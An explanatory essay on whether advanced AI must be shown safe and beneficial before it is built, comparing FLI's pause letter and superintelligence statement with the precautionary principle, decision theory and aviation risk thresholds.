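# Must AI be shown beneficial and safe before it is built? Precautionary standards in AI and other high-stakes technologies

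## What does the standard demand, and how does it differ from the precautionary principle?

A precautionary standard is a rule about what someone must show before starting an activity that might do serious harm. For example, a company may not sell a new drug until it has produced evidence of what the drug does. Most software has no such standard. Since 2023, a growing group of AI researchers, politicians and celebrities has argued that the most powerful AI systems need one, and that it should apply before anyone builds them. The drug rule applies later, since a company may make a compound to test it.

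The best-known wording of the standard comes from *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By early May, 27,565 people had signed it. The letter also contains a more general rule that labs should not develop powerful AI systems until "we are confident" that the effects "will be positive" and that any risks will be "manageable".

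"Confident" is weaker than "certain", since people can be confident of things that turn out to be false. The letter doesn't define "we", but FLI clearly does not mean the companies alone, since it objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders" and wants independent outside experts to audit the work.

"Positive" has to mean positive on balance, since no technology, not even antibiotics, has only good effects. That is still demanding, because someone has to forecast the benefits and harms of a system that does not exist yet, add them up across everyone it might affect, and defend the total. "Manageable" makes the standard less strict, because a managed risk still exists. FLI therefore accepts some residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all precautions.

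The confidence must be "well justified" and must increase on a sliding scale with "the magnitude of a system's potential effects". Such a scale can be steep. Suppose a society tolerates an expected loss of T lives from an activity, calculated as the probability of an accident, p, times the number of people it would kill, M. The highest tolerable probability is then p = T/M, which shrinks as M grows. If T = 0.01, an accident that would kill 100 people may have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, and one that would kill all eight billion people may have a probability of at most about 1 in 800 billion. FLI gives no such formula, and a regulator could build the scale differently, but on any scale like this one the required confidence approaches certainty, without reaching it, as the stakes approach extinction. Because FLI wrote "effects" and not "harms", a system with enormous benefits would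 also need more justification than a trivial one.

Elsewhere the letter sets a higher standard. FLI wanted the labs and outside experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, and any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal trials use the same standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be. The burden of proof determines who has to supply that evidence. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries the burden, and the high standard protects the accused. FLI puts the burden on the developer, who is in the position of the accused but has to prove safety to the standard that courts require for proving guilt.

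In a footnote to that phrase, FLI claims "ample legal precedent" and gives one example, the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The example does not support the phrase. Under Principle 1.4 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in its current form, AI systems should function appropriately and not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks", which leaves room for reasonable ones. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, the commentary to which FLI's footnote links, cites consumer protection law as an area where governments have already worked out what an unreasonable risk is. Consumer protection law is much more lenient than criminal law. OECD Recommendations are also not legally binding.

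### Three readings

So the letter alone supports at least two different demands. People who argue about "the standard" often mean different ones, so it helps to name them.

| Reading | What must be shown | By whom | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | The benefit is certain and every serious harm is avoidable | The developer, before development | Certainty |
| Threshold | The risk is below a stated level and the benefits outweigh it | The developer, usually to a regulator or outside experts | Strong evidence, and stronger as the possible harm grows |
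| Duty of care | The developer took reasonable precautions, whatever the outcome | Often the regulator or the injured person, who must show that the precautions fell short | Usually "more likely than not" |

The difference matters in practice when something goes wrong. On the strict reading, one serious accident that nobody could have prevented is enough to show that the developer should never have started. On the threshold reading, everyone may have followed the rule and the same accident still happened, because one-in-a-million events sometimes occur. A court applying a duty of care would look at what a sensible developer would have done beforehand, and hardly at the accident itself.

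The letter fits the threshold reading best. "Manageable" is hard to reconcile with the strict reading, and "beyond a reasonable doubt" is a much higher standard than reasonable care. But FLI doesn't specify the threshold. It gives no number for acceptable risk and no method for weighing benefits against that risk.

The strict reading depends on the idea of an avoidable harm. A harm is avoidable if people can foresee it, or detect it in time, and then prevent, stop or reverse it. This is easy to confuse with being improbable. Kitchen fires are fairly common but mostly avoidable, because the alarm goes off and someone puts the fire out. An impact by a large asteroid that astronomers first spot a week beforehand is extremely improbable, but nobody could do much about it.

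The chance of lasting damage is roughly the chance that something goes wrong times the chance that nobody then catches and corrects it. A developer can keep this chance small by reducing either factor, but each requires different evidence. Showing that failures are rare requires counting them over many trials, while showing that they are correctable requires evidence that monitors notice them, that somebody can still switch the system off, and that people can undo whatever it did in the meantime. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice every day is easy to patch, but nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are on thousands of private computers, even if people rarely misuse it.

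The OECD principle contains both ideas. Its clause on unreasonable risk is followed by one solely about avoidability, which covers mechanisms to override, repair or decommission a system that misbehaves. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* similarly distinguishes measures that constrain the possibility of a harm from measures that limit its scope and make it easier to control.

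### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried again on 22 October 2025 with a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They say the prohibition should not be lifted without both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

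Almost 65,000 people signed the call to ban the development of superintelligence within weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. They included eight Nobel laureates, the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and staff of the companies trying to build superintelligence. Steve Bannon also signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The count later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and in 2026 the idea of a ban appeared in bills in the US Congress.

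The Statement covers less ground than the letter but has no end date. It allows ordinary AI development to continue and replaces the letter's six-month pause with a moratorium that lasts until two conditions hold. Unlike the letter, it doesn't require anyone to show that superintelligence would do any good, unless the public insists on this before consenting. The words "safely and controllably" cover both of the ideas above, harms that are rare and harms that people can still stop.

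"Broad scientific consensus" partly settles who "we" are. It is an odd standard of proof, because it measures agreement among experts without specifying what they must agree on. Scientists might agree that the risk is zero, or that it is one in a million and worth taking, and either could count as "safely". Public buy-in is a separate condition that concerns consent, since the public might refuse a safe system or welcome a dangerous one.

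The signatories read the Statement differently. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's press release for the launch, now carrying a later date on its website, collects some of their comments. Bengio wants science to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is close to the strict reading. Russell says the Statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a simple request for "adequate safety measures". That sounds much more like a duty of care, although a lot depends on what "adequate" means. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) signed on a threshold reading. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he says he wants the risk of everyone dying to be very low, "not zero, but far lower than it is now". He doubts that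 anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He argues that people handle most dangerous things by bringing the risk down to an acceptable level, because going without them also has downsides.

Mowshowitz also records an objection from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. Ball wrote that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research could proceed under such a rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that the drafters included the clause as a concession to people like Ball. The word "proven" is not in the Statement, so part of Ball's objection applies only to the strict reading. His point about research is harder to answer, because some of the work needed to produce a scientific consensus involves building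 increasingly capable systems, and the Statement does not distinguish research on superintelligence from development of it.

Alongside the Statement, the Future of Life Institute published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults that a polling firm conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Some 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. In separate questions, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

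The 64% figure on superhuman AI combines two answers. In the pollster's own report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% of adults chose "never", which leaves about 34% who chose the conditional rule in the Statement. The press release reports the whole 64% as support for the conditional rule. The "never" group would probably prefer a conditional ban to no ban, but only about a third of adults chose the conditional rule.

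The questions about regulation let respondents support several approaches at once. Among people who work in AI and machine learning, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so some of them must have backed both. Answers also depend on the options offered. For its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the AI Policy Institute questioned 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and a temporary ban to no rules by 63% to 17%, according to the summary in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. These results are good evidence that Americans dislike the absence of rules, but weak evidence for any one reading of "proven safe", which might mean certainty to one respondent and decent testing to another.

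### The precautionary principle

The standard clearly resembles the precautionary principle, though FLI does not mention the principle in the letter or the Statement. The principle is a family of rules for acting on a threat of serious harm before scientists have established how real the threat is. It developed in environmental law and has no agreed wording. The OECD notes that academics have identified at least 19 definitions.

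Governments agreed on one of the most influential versions of the precautionary principle at the 1992 Earth Summit, as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it.

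Principle 15 bars a government from using uncertainty as a reason to do nothing about a possible disaster. A modest response is still allowed, the activity stays legal unless the government decides otherwise, and nobody has to prove anything. FLI's rule, by contrast, forbids the developer from going ahead while the outcome is in doubt. If Principle 15 covered AI, which it does not, a country could let its companies build superintelligence next year and comply by imposing some cost-effective safety measures, but it would still violate the Statement.

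Environmentalists wanted a stronger precautionary principle than the one in the Rio Declaration. In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. In their statement, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they called for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They put the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public", and wanted decision-makers to examine every alternative, including no action.

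The Wingspread participants did not specify how strong the proponent's evidence must be. The organisers' own introduction goes further and requires that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, adopted a policy that also requires proof of harmlessness (*We support the precautionary principle*, 2001). Taken literally, this is the safety half of the strict reading, and no car or vaccine would meet it. But shifting the burden of proof is separate from raising the standard of proof. A legislature could make AI developers supply all the evidence and still require them to show only that safety is more likely than not.

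Scholars distinguish weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle. A post on a trade law blog, *The Precautionary Principle* (2006), reproduces definitions of both by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Under the weak version, regulators need not wait for decisive evidence of harm before they act. Under the strong version, when an activity carries a risk of significant damage and there is real uncertainty about that risk, they should block the activity until science shows that the damage will not happen. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) defines the strong version as one that puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, and rejects it as paralysing. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) defends the strong version because this burden makes firms research the dangers of their own products. In *Environmental Regulatory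 Decision making under Uncertainty*, Stewart argues that uncertainty alone does not justify precaution, but that regulators should take account of people's aversion to large harms and the value of waiting for better information.

FLI's standard is a strong version of the precautionary principle by Sunstein's definitions, on both the strict and threshold readings. This matters when its defenders cite governments' wide acceptance of the principle, because governments mostly accept the weak version. A briefing from the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), reports that most experts do not think the principle calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

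The European Union, which takes the principle more seriously than most, adopted the threshold reading in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). Regulators start with a scientific evaluation. They may invoke the principle only after identifying a potentially dangerous effect whose likelihood the science cannot determine precisely, so pure speculation is not enough. Their measures should be proportional to a chosen level of protection and "must not aim at zero risk". A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response. Politicians should decide how much risk is acceptable.

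Drugs, pesticides and food additives already need prior approval in the EU, which means that the law treats them as hazardous until businesses do the scientific work to show otherwise. The Commission counts placing the burden of proof on businesses as one way of applying the precautionary principle, but wants regulators to consider it case by case rather than make it a general rule. Even prior approval has an exception for test purposes. FLI's rule, as written, has no such exception, and a lab that may not train a system cannot test it. The Commission ties the length of a precautionary measure to scientific progress rather than a fixed date, and the Statement's signatories want a ban on superintelligence to end the same way.

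Almost none of this concerns the half of FLI's 2023 sentence about positive effects. Neither Principle 15 nor the Wingspread statement addresses whether an activity does any good. The Commission does weigh the benefits and costs of acting or failing to act against a risk. That calculation can include the benefits that would be lost if a product were banned, but the product's maker does not have to prove those benefits before starting.

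The exception is the oldest of the four texts, the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), which passed by 111 votes to 1, with the United States against and 18 abstentions. The requirements in Article 11 depend on the level of risk. States should avoid activities likely to cause irreversible damage to nature, while activities that may merely disturb it need an assessment beforehand. Between these are activities likely to pose a significant risk. The people who want to go ahead with them must "demonstrate that expected benefits outweigh potential damage to nature", and where the possible ill effects "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed".

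Article 11 of the Charter is the closest precedent for FLI's sentence. It requires proponents to prove benefit and to stop in case of doubt. The requirement to stop is stricter than anything in the letter. FLI describes the latest AI systems as ones that nobody, including their makers, can "understand, predict, or reliably control", and under a rule like article 11 that description would be enough to end the work. But the Charter covers only damage to nature, and a General Assembly resolution of this kind does not bind states. When governments wrote Principle 15 ten years later, they left out both the proof of benefit and the requirement to stop.

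## Does a demand for certainty rule out every choice, including doing nothing?

Critics have argued for decades that nobody could obey a precautionary rule that demanded certainty, because no evidence can show an activity to be free of risk, and banning the activity has risks of its own. If they are right, the strict reading forbids both building advanced AI and not building it. Much of their argument is sound, but they mostly aim it at rules stricter than FLI's letter, so it may not fully apply to the milder readings.

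### Can anyone prove that a risk is zero?

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called the demand for guaranteed safety "trial without error" in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Under such a rule, nobody may try anything until they can show that it will do no harm, yet people mostly learn what does harm by trying things. *Safety, risk and the precautionary principle*, a paper on genetically engineered crops from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues that a rule requiring an assurance of absolute safety would forbid everything, because every activity carries some risk and science can never prove the absence of a risk. The paper calls this "an impossible standard".

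The logic is correct for anything that people learn from experience. "This drug never causes liver failure" is a claim about every patient who will ever take it. Even after a million patients have taken the drug without liver failure, the next one could develop it and disprove the claim. A developer who says that an AI model will never help anyone build a weapon is making the same kind of claim.

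A developer who must show that every serious harm is "avoidable" still has to justify claims about every future case. The developer need not predict each harm, because a reliable off switch also deals with harms that nobody predicted. But the developer then has to show that somebody will always notice in time and that the switch will always work.

Evidence can still show that a risk is small. If a million patients stay healthy, a one-in-a-billion side effect remains possible, but a one-in-a-hundred side effect is extremely unlikely. How far testing can go with AI is a separate question. The think tank's own paper describes a regulator that works this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency has manufacturers find the highest dose of an insecticide that causes no observable harm to laboratory animals. It divides this dose by 10 because people differ from animals, by another 10 because people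 differ from one another, and often by a third 10 to protect children. Once an insecticide has met the requirements, the agency must allow it on the market. Under the threshold reading, the manufacturer has done enough by meeting a stated requirement, even though nobody has proved that a thousandth of the dose is harmless.

The ecologist William Clark makes a version of this objection in *Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs* (Clark, 1980), where he compares risk assessment with witch trials. Inquisitors asked "Are you a witch?", and no observation could force the answer "no". They expected a witch to deny it, so they tortured the accused until she confessed. Clark thinks that regulators who ask "Is this a risk?" have the same problem. If a chemical passes one test, they can always try a more sensitive test, a higher dose or another species. They have no "stopping rule", so they continue until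 they find an effect or run out of money.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because there were no witches, whereas some chemicals do cause cancer. But Clark's worry applies to AI, since a model that has refused a dangerous request a thousand times might still comply with a more cleverly worded one. Clark also describes a remedy. In 1610 the inquisitor Alonso Salazar y Frías reviewed the burnings at Logroño in Spain and found no actual witchcraft. He banned torture and required independent evidence for accusations, without ruling on whether witches existed, and the number of trials fell steeply. His rules made it possible to answer "no" without proving a negative. A regulator can do the same for AI developers by saying in advance which results will be good enough.

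### Building and not building

Sunstein argues that refusing to approve something because nobody can prove it safe violates a strong precautionary principle too, since refusal can also cause harm. Slow drug approval protects patients from bad drugs but deprives them of good ones. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Ground-level ozone damages health but may also reduce skin cancer and cataracts, so a regulator who must act on every possible harm would have to both control it and leave it alone.

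Even the cost of a regulation may kill people, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. The US government once planned to cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of over $200 million a year. Sunstein reports that the stricter limit might save as few as six lives a year, though in the worst case the old limit might be killing over a hundred people a year. One careful study estimated that regulation causes one death for every $15 million spent, and at that rate the stricter limit would kill about 13 people a year. Other estimates range from $7 million to $50 million per death, and Sunstein doesn't endorse any of them. But someone who must take precautions against unproven harms must also consider the deaths that regulation might cause.

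The same thing happens with AI under the strict reading, which allows a project to proceed only if the benefit is certain and every serious harm is avoidable. Suppose a lab wants to build a system that might do medical research better than any human team. The benefit isn't certain, because the system might find nothing useful. The lab also can't show that every serious harm is avoidable, because someone might steal the model and design a virus with it before anyone noticed. So the lab can't build the system under this rule.

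Read strictly, the rule also forbids a government to forgo the system. The benefit of forgoing it would be preventing a disaster, but the system might never have caused one, or another country might build it anyway. The harm would be losing whatever the system would have discovered. If it would have found a cure for a cancer, some patients will die without that cure. Their deaths can't be reversed, and nobody will detect the harm because nobody knows which cures are missing. Building a weaker system or waiting ten years fails in the same way. Less may be at stake, but the strict reading doesn't take the size of benefits or harms into account.

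FLI could reply that its rule covers only the development of AI, so the rule can't forbid inaction. This is true, so the letter doesn't contradict itself even on the strict reading. But Sunstein argues that precautionary rules give guidance only because people look at some risks and ignore others. People do this partly because they mind losses more than missed gains, and partly because they wrongly think of nature as benign.

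There are better reasons than these to treat the two options differently. A society that decides not to build superintelligence can change its mind next year, whereas extinction is permanent. This seems to me the obvious argument, but it relies on comparing the two options rather than on demanding certainty.

The death of everyone and the deaths of some patients are both serious and irreversible, so a strict reading of the precautionary principle provides no way to distinguish them. Sunstein does not object to a principle that calls for close attention to unlikely catastrophes and weighing them against the other risks, but he says such a principle is much less distinctive.

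Some defenders of precaution accept that it applies equally to every option, including doing nothing. Stirling (2016) says so in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, and adds that no wording of the principle is a complete decision rule. He wants regulators to compare a wide range of options and scrutinise claimed benefits as closely as alleged risks. Regulators can do this and still reach a decision, but only if they stop demanding certainty.

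### Peterson's theorem

The philosopher Martin Peterson argues in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) that no version of the principle, even one that does not demand certainty, can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He proves that precaution conflicts with other conditions that a sensible decision rule should meet. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) explains the stronger of his two theorems, which has four conditions.

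| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Precaution | If two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, neither of them negligibly unlikely, and one option is sufficiently more likely to do so, prefer the other option |
| Trade-offs (the "Archimedean" condition) | If an option's ordinary outcomes get worse, some reduction in its chance of catastrophe makes up for this exactly |
| Dominance | If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other |
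| Total order | Rank all the options consistently, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C |

Nobody can satisfy all four. Suppose that one design for an AI system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a good chance of curing a disease. A second design is less likely to find the cure. By the trade-off condition, there is some lower chance of catastrophe, say 1%, at which the second design is exactly as good as the first. But if twice the risk counts as "sufficiently more likely", the precaution condition makes the second design better. It can't be both better and exactly as good. (Peterson's proof uses rough rankings of likelihood, not percentages.)

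Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but rejects the conditions. Applying them requires a list of every possible outcome, and many people think precaution matters most when no such list exists. For example, when companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons, nobody foresaw that the chemicals would damage the ozone layer.

Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's precaution condition depends only on the most likely way for each option to go wrong. For example, there might be two plans for repairing a leaking nuclear plant. The first has one scenario in which the repair team dies, with a probability of 20%. The second has five such scenarios with a probability of 10% each, or 50% in total. The second plan is preferable under Peterson's condition because 10% is less than 20%, but no advocate of precaution would choose it.

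The most important disagreement is about trade-offs. As Peterson describes it, the precautionary principle holds that some outcomes are too bad to risk even for an enormous benefit. Someone who believes this has already rejected the trade-off condition. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that he could deal with each objection. In a second response, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) says that an advocate of precaution is only "being inconsistent with something she does not adhere to". On this view, the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis, and choosing between them in those cases is a question of values.

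Rush Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since made that departure harder to defend. He proves a similar result without assuming dominance or a total order, and with a much weaker condition on trade-offs. The condition requires only one pair of options, with the same possible outcomes, where a person may accept the one that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. To avoid this result, an advocate of precaution has to say that no benefit could justify such an increase in risk, unless the risk is negligible.

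That exception leaves room for the threshold reading. For example, a regulator could refuse all trade-offs while the chance of catastrophe is above one in a million, and weigh costs and benefits normally below that. This rule is consistent with both theorems. It is odd that a tiny difference in risk across the threshold can outweigh any benefit, but speed limits and blood alcohol limits are odd in the same way.

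### Repairing the principle

One way to repair the principle is to limit when it applies. The maximin rule tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows why nobody should use it all the time. Suppose that one option pays 7 or 6, depending on what happens, and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, even if there is a 99% chance that the second would pay 15. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), therefore sets four conditions. He takes the first three from John Rawls and adds the last himself. People should use maximin only when:

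- they have no reliable way to estimate the probabilities
- they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees
- the other options have unacceptable possible outcomes
- the threats are realistic

An ordinary chatbot doesn't meet these conditions, because its worst realistic outcome is tolerable. Superintelligence comes closer to meeting them, because human extinction is unacceptable and its probability is very hard to estimate. But critics dispute that extinction is a realistic threat, and someone with a fatal illness may care a great deal about what a superintelligence could do for medicine. If all four conditions hold, Gardiner's rule supports a moratorium that ends when people can estimate the probabilities, because the case for maximin lapses once they can. This position is closer to the Statement on Superintelligence than to the strict reading, because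 it doesn't require anyone to show that the risk is zero.

Not everyone accepts the conditions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions about the standard cases. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases worst-case reasoning on an aversion to risk rather than on unknown probabilities. If the second paper is right, people could still give extra weight to the worst case after they had good estimates of the probabilities.

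The requirement that threats be realistic is essential. In *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, Beyleveld and Brownsword consider regulators who know only that the probability of a harm is somewhere between 0 and 1. They argue that preventing the harm is rational if it would be worse than losing the technology's benefits. This gives a clear answer when only one option could lead to such a harm. But humanity could also die in a pandemic that a superintelligence would have stopped. If a bare possibility is enough to justify precaution, regulators have reason to rule out both building superintelligence and not building it, which is the problem Sunstein raised.

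Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) addresses this problem directly. Boyer-Kassem's review, *Le principe de précaution est-il bien raisonnable ?* (2016), describes the book as a defence of a reasonable use of the principle. Steel treats a precautionary rule as having three adjustable parts: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what people should do about it. He requires precautions to be proportional, which includes being consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule that justifies it doesn't also condemn it, and efficient if it has the fewest bad side effects of the consistent options.

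One version that Steel considers would ban or severely restrict any activity that could lead to a catastrophe through a "scientifically plausible mechanism". Suppose there is such a mechanism for superintelligence. A ban passes the consistency test unless the ban could itself cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Slower economic growth wouldn't count because it isn't a catastrophe, but the unstopped pandemic might. If it did, Steel would have regulators adjust the rule, for example by requiring stronger evidence, until it no longer prohibited the precaution it required. The adjusted rule might then permit superintelligence, so consistency guarantees that the rule allows some option, but not necessarily a cautious one.

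Peterson had once helped to defend the principle. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) respond to the complaints that it is vague, absolutist, risky, a value judgement and unscientific. They concede that it is vague, but say that its advocates can fix this by specifying the threat, the level of evidence, the action and whether the action is compulsory. They reply that waiting for full scientific proof is also a value judgement. They also argue that a cautious regulator isn't unscientific, because she can interpret the evidence as her colleagues do but act on less of it.

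In answer to absolutism, they imagine a food colouring with a 1 in 10 million trillion chance of giving someone cancer over a lifetime, which an absolutist would ban. They would avoid such a ban by requiring a certain amount of evidence before anyone takes precautions, or by ignoring risks below a very low level. The second method requires only confidence that the probability is below that level, not an exact figure. This is the threshold reading again, though nobody yet knows how to establish even that much for superintelligence.

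Sandin and colleagues respond to the complaint that precautions create new risks by saying that this happens when the problem is defined too narrowly, which would spoil any decision rule. They recommend applying the principle to the precautions as well. This is good advice if the principle has an evidence threshold, but under the strict reading it leads to paralysis, because the precautions can't be proven safe either.

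Kaebnick, Heitman and colleagues, in *Technology Governance*, reach a similar conclusion from a real case. They had worked on a 2016 report by the US National Academies about gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population much faster than normal inheritance allows. A gene drive might wipe out an invasive mouse on one island and then reach mice elsewhere. Kaebnick and colleagues say the charge that precaution is impossible to follow is plausible only if any uncertainty triggers precautions. The report used more specific triggers, such as possible unwanted effects on an ecosystem. It recommended phased research, with criteria for moving between phases set beforehand, and an ecological risk assessment before any release.

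They expect that such rules would stop some releases, but not the research. This only partly answers Dean Ball's complaint that research could not proceed under a rule of "until proven safe", because the gene drive rules put the hardest test before release, while FLI wants one before development. For AI, the early phases would have to use weaker systems, and the regulator would have to know how much it can learn about a strong system from a weak one.

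### How sure is sure enough?

If certainty is impossible, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. In a 1953 paper that Sandin and colleagues quote, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this can't be a purely scientific decision. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought that the strength required should depend on "how serious a mistake would be". Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that this risk arises well before scientists reach a final conclusion, for example when a pathologist decides whether an ambiguous slide of rat liver shows a tumour. Someone testing an AI model makes the same kind of decision when judging whether a strange answer is a warning sign or a glitch.

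Some philosophers reply that moral values should have no influence on whether scientists accept a hypothesis. Even if they are right, whoever decides whether to build the system still has to weigh the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, L the loss from building a dangerous system, and B the benefit lost by forgoing a safe one. Building has the better expected result only if

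p × L < (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p < B / (B + L).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer needs to be only just over 50% sure that the system is safe, which is the "more likely than not" standard used in civil courts. If building a dangerous system is nine times worse, the developer has to be more than 90% sure. If it is 999,999 times worse, the developer has to be more than 99.9999% sure.

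The best defence of the sliding scale in FLI's letter is that a single rule can require far more evidence for a superintelligence than for a spam filter, because a mistake with the superintelligence would be worse. People who demand that extra evidence needn't be irrational or afraid of technology. An aversion to large losses, which Sunstein regards as common, would make the scale steeper.

But the argument supports a slightly different rule from FLI's. The letter requires more confidence the larger a system's "effects", good or bad. In the formula, a larger possible harm raises the required confidence and a larger possible benefit lowers it, because wrongly forgoing the system would then mean losing more. FLI could reply that systems with huge benefits are usually powerful enough to do huge harm. That is probably true, but then the possible harm, rather than the benefit, justifies the extra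 caution.

The required confidence reaches 100% only if L is infinite. Some people consider human extinction infinitely bad, or so bad that no benefit could compensate for it. For them, the strict reading applies again and rules out every choice, because forgoing AI also leaves some chance of extinction.

The formula doesn't give a value for p, and experts disagree about it enormously. Rush Stewart, who mentions slowing AI research as an example of such deep uncertainty, suggests a two-step approach. Decision-makers first keep every option that comes out best on at least one reasonable set of probabilities and values, then use caution to choose among those. They can therefore choose waiting out of caution if building a system is best on some reasonable estimates and waiting is best on others, but not if building is best on all of them.

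### Which readings survive

The strict reading is impossible to obey if it applies to every option, because even doing nothing cannot meet a demand for certainty. If it applies only to development, it can be obeyed, but it is a permanent ban because no developer could ever satisfy it. People who want a permanent ban would do better to say so, and Ball said he would have objected less if they had.

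The threshold reading survives this objection if its supporters state how much evidence they want and count the risks of waiting as well as those of building. Developers could then meet the demand in principle, but they may be unable to in practice if the limit on acceptable risk is low enough and the evidence poor enough.

The objection that a demand for certainty rules out every choice doesn't apply to the duty-of-care reading, because a developer can take reasonable precautions without proving anything about the outcome. This is also the reading's weakness, because a developer could take every reasonable precaution known today and still run a risk of extinction that the threshold reading would forbid.

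## How much risk do aviation, nuclear power and food law accept?

The threshold reading requires a specific threshold, which FLI has never given. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and food have had to set thresholds because they regularly approve things that could kill people. Their rules are among the strictest in any industry, but nearly all accept some residual risk. The main exception is a 1958 American food law.

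### Aviation

A US airliner may not fly passengers unless its manufacturer has shown that any catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable" and that no single failure can cause one. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the plane. Such a failure is extremely improbable if nobody expects it to happen even once during the combined operating lives of all planes of that type. The FAA puts that probability at about one in a billion per flight hour. It allows less serious failures to happen more often.

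| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths | About 1 in 1 billion |

This is a working version of the sliding scale in FLI's letter. Each step up in severity makes the acceptable probability 100 times smaller.

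The one-in-a-billion figure came from rough arithmetic in the 1960s. British regulators certifying the Concorde estimated that airliners had about one severe accident per million flight hours, and that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted fewer than one accident caused by faulty systems per 10 million hours. To avoid adding up every hazard on the plane, they assumed its systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways and divided the limit equally among them, which came to one per billion flight hours for each. The threshold is therefore based on how dangerous flying already was, not on a theory of how much danger passengers ought to accept.

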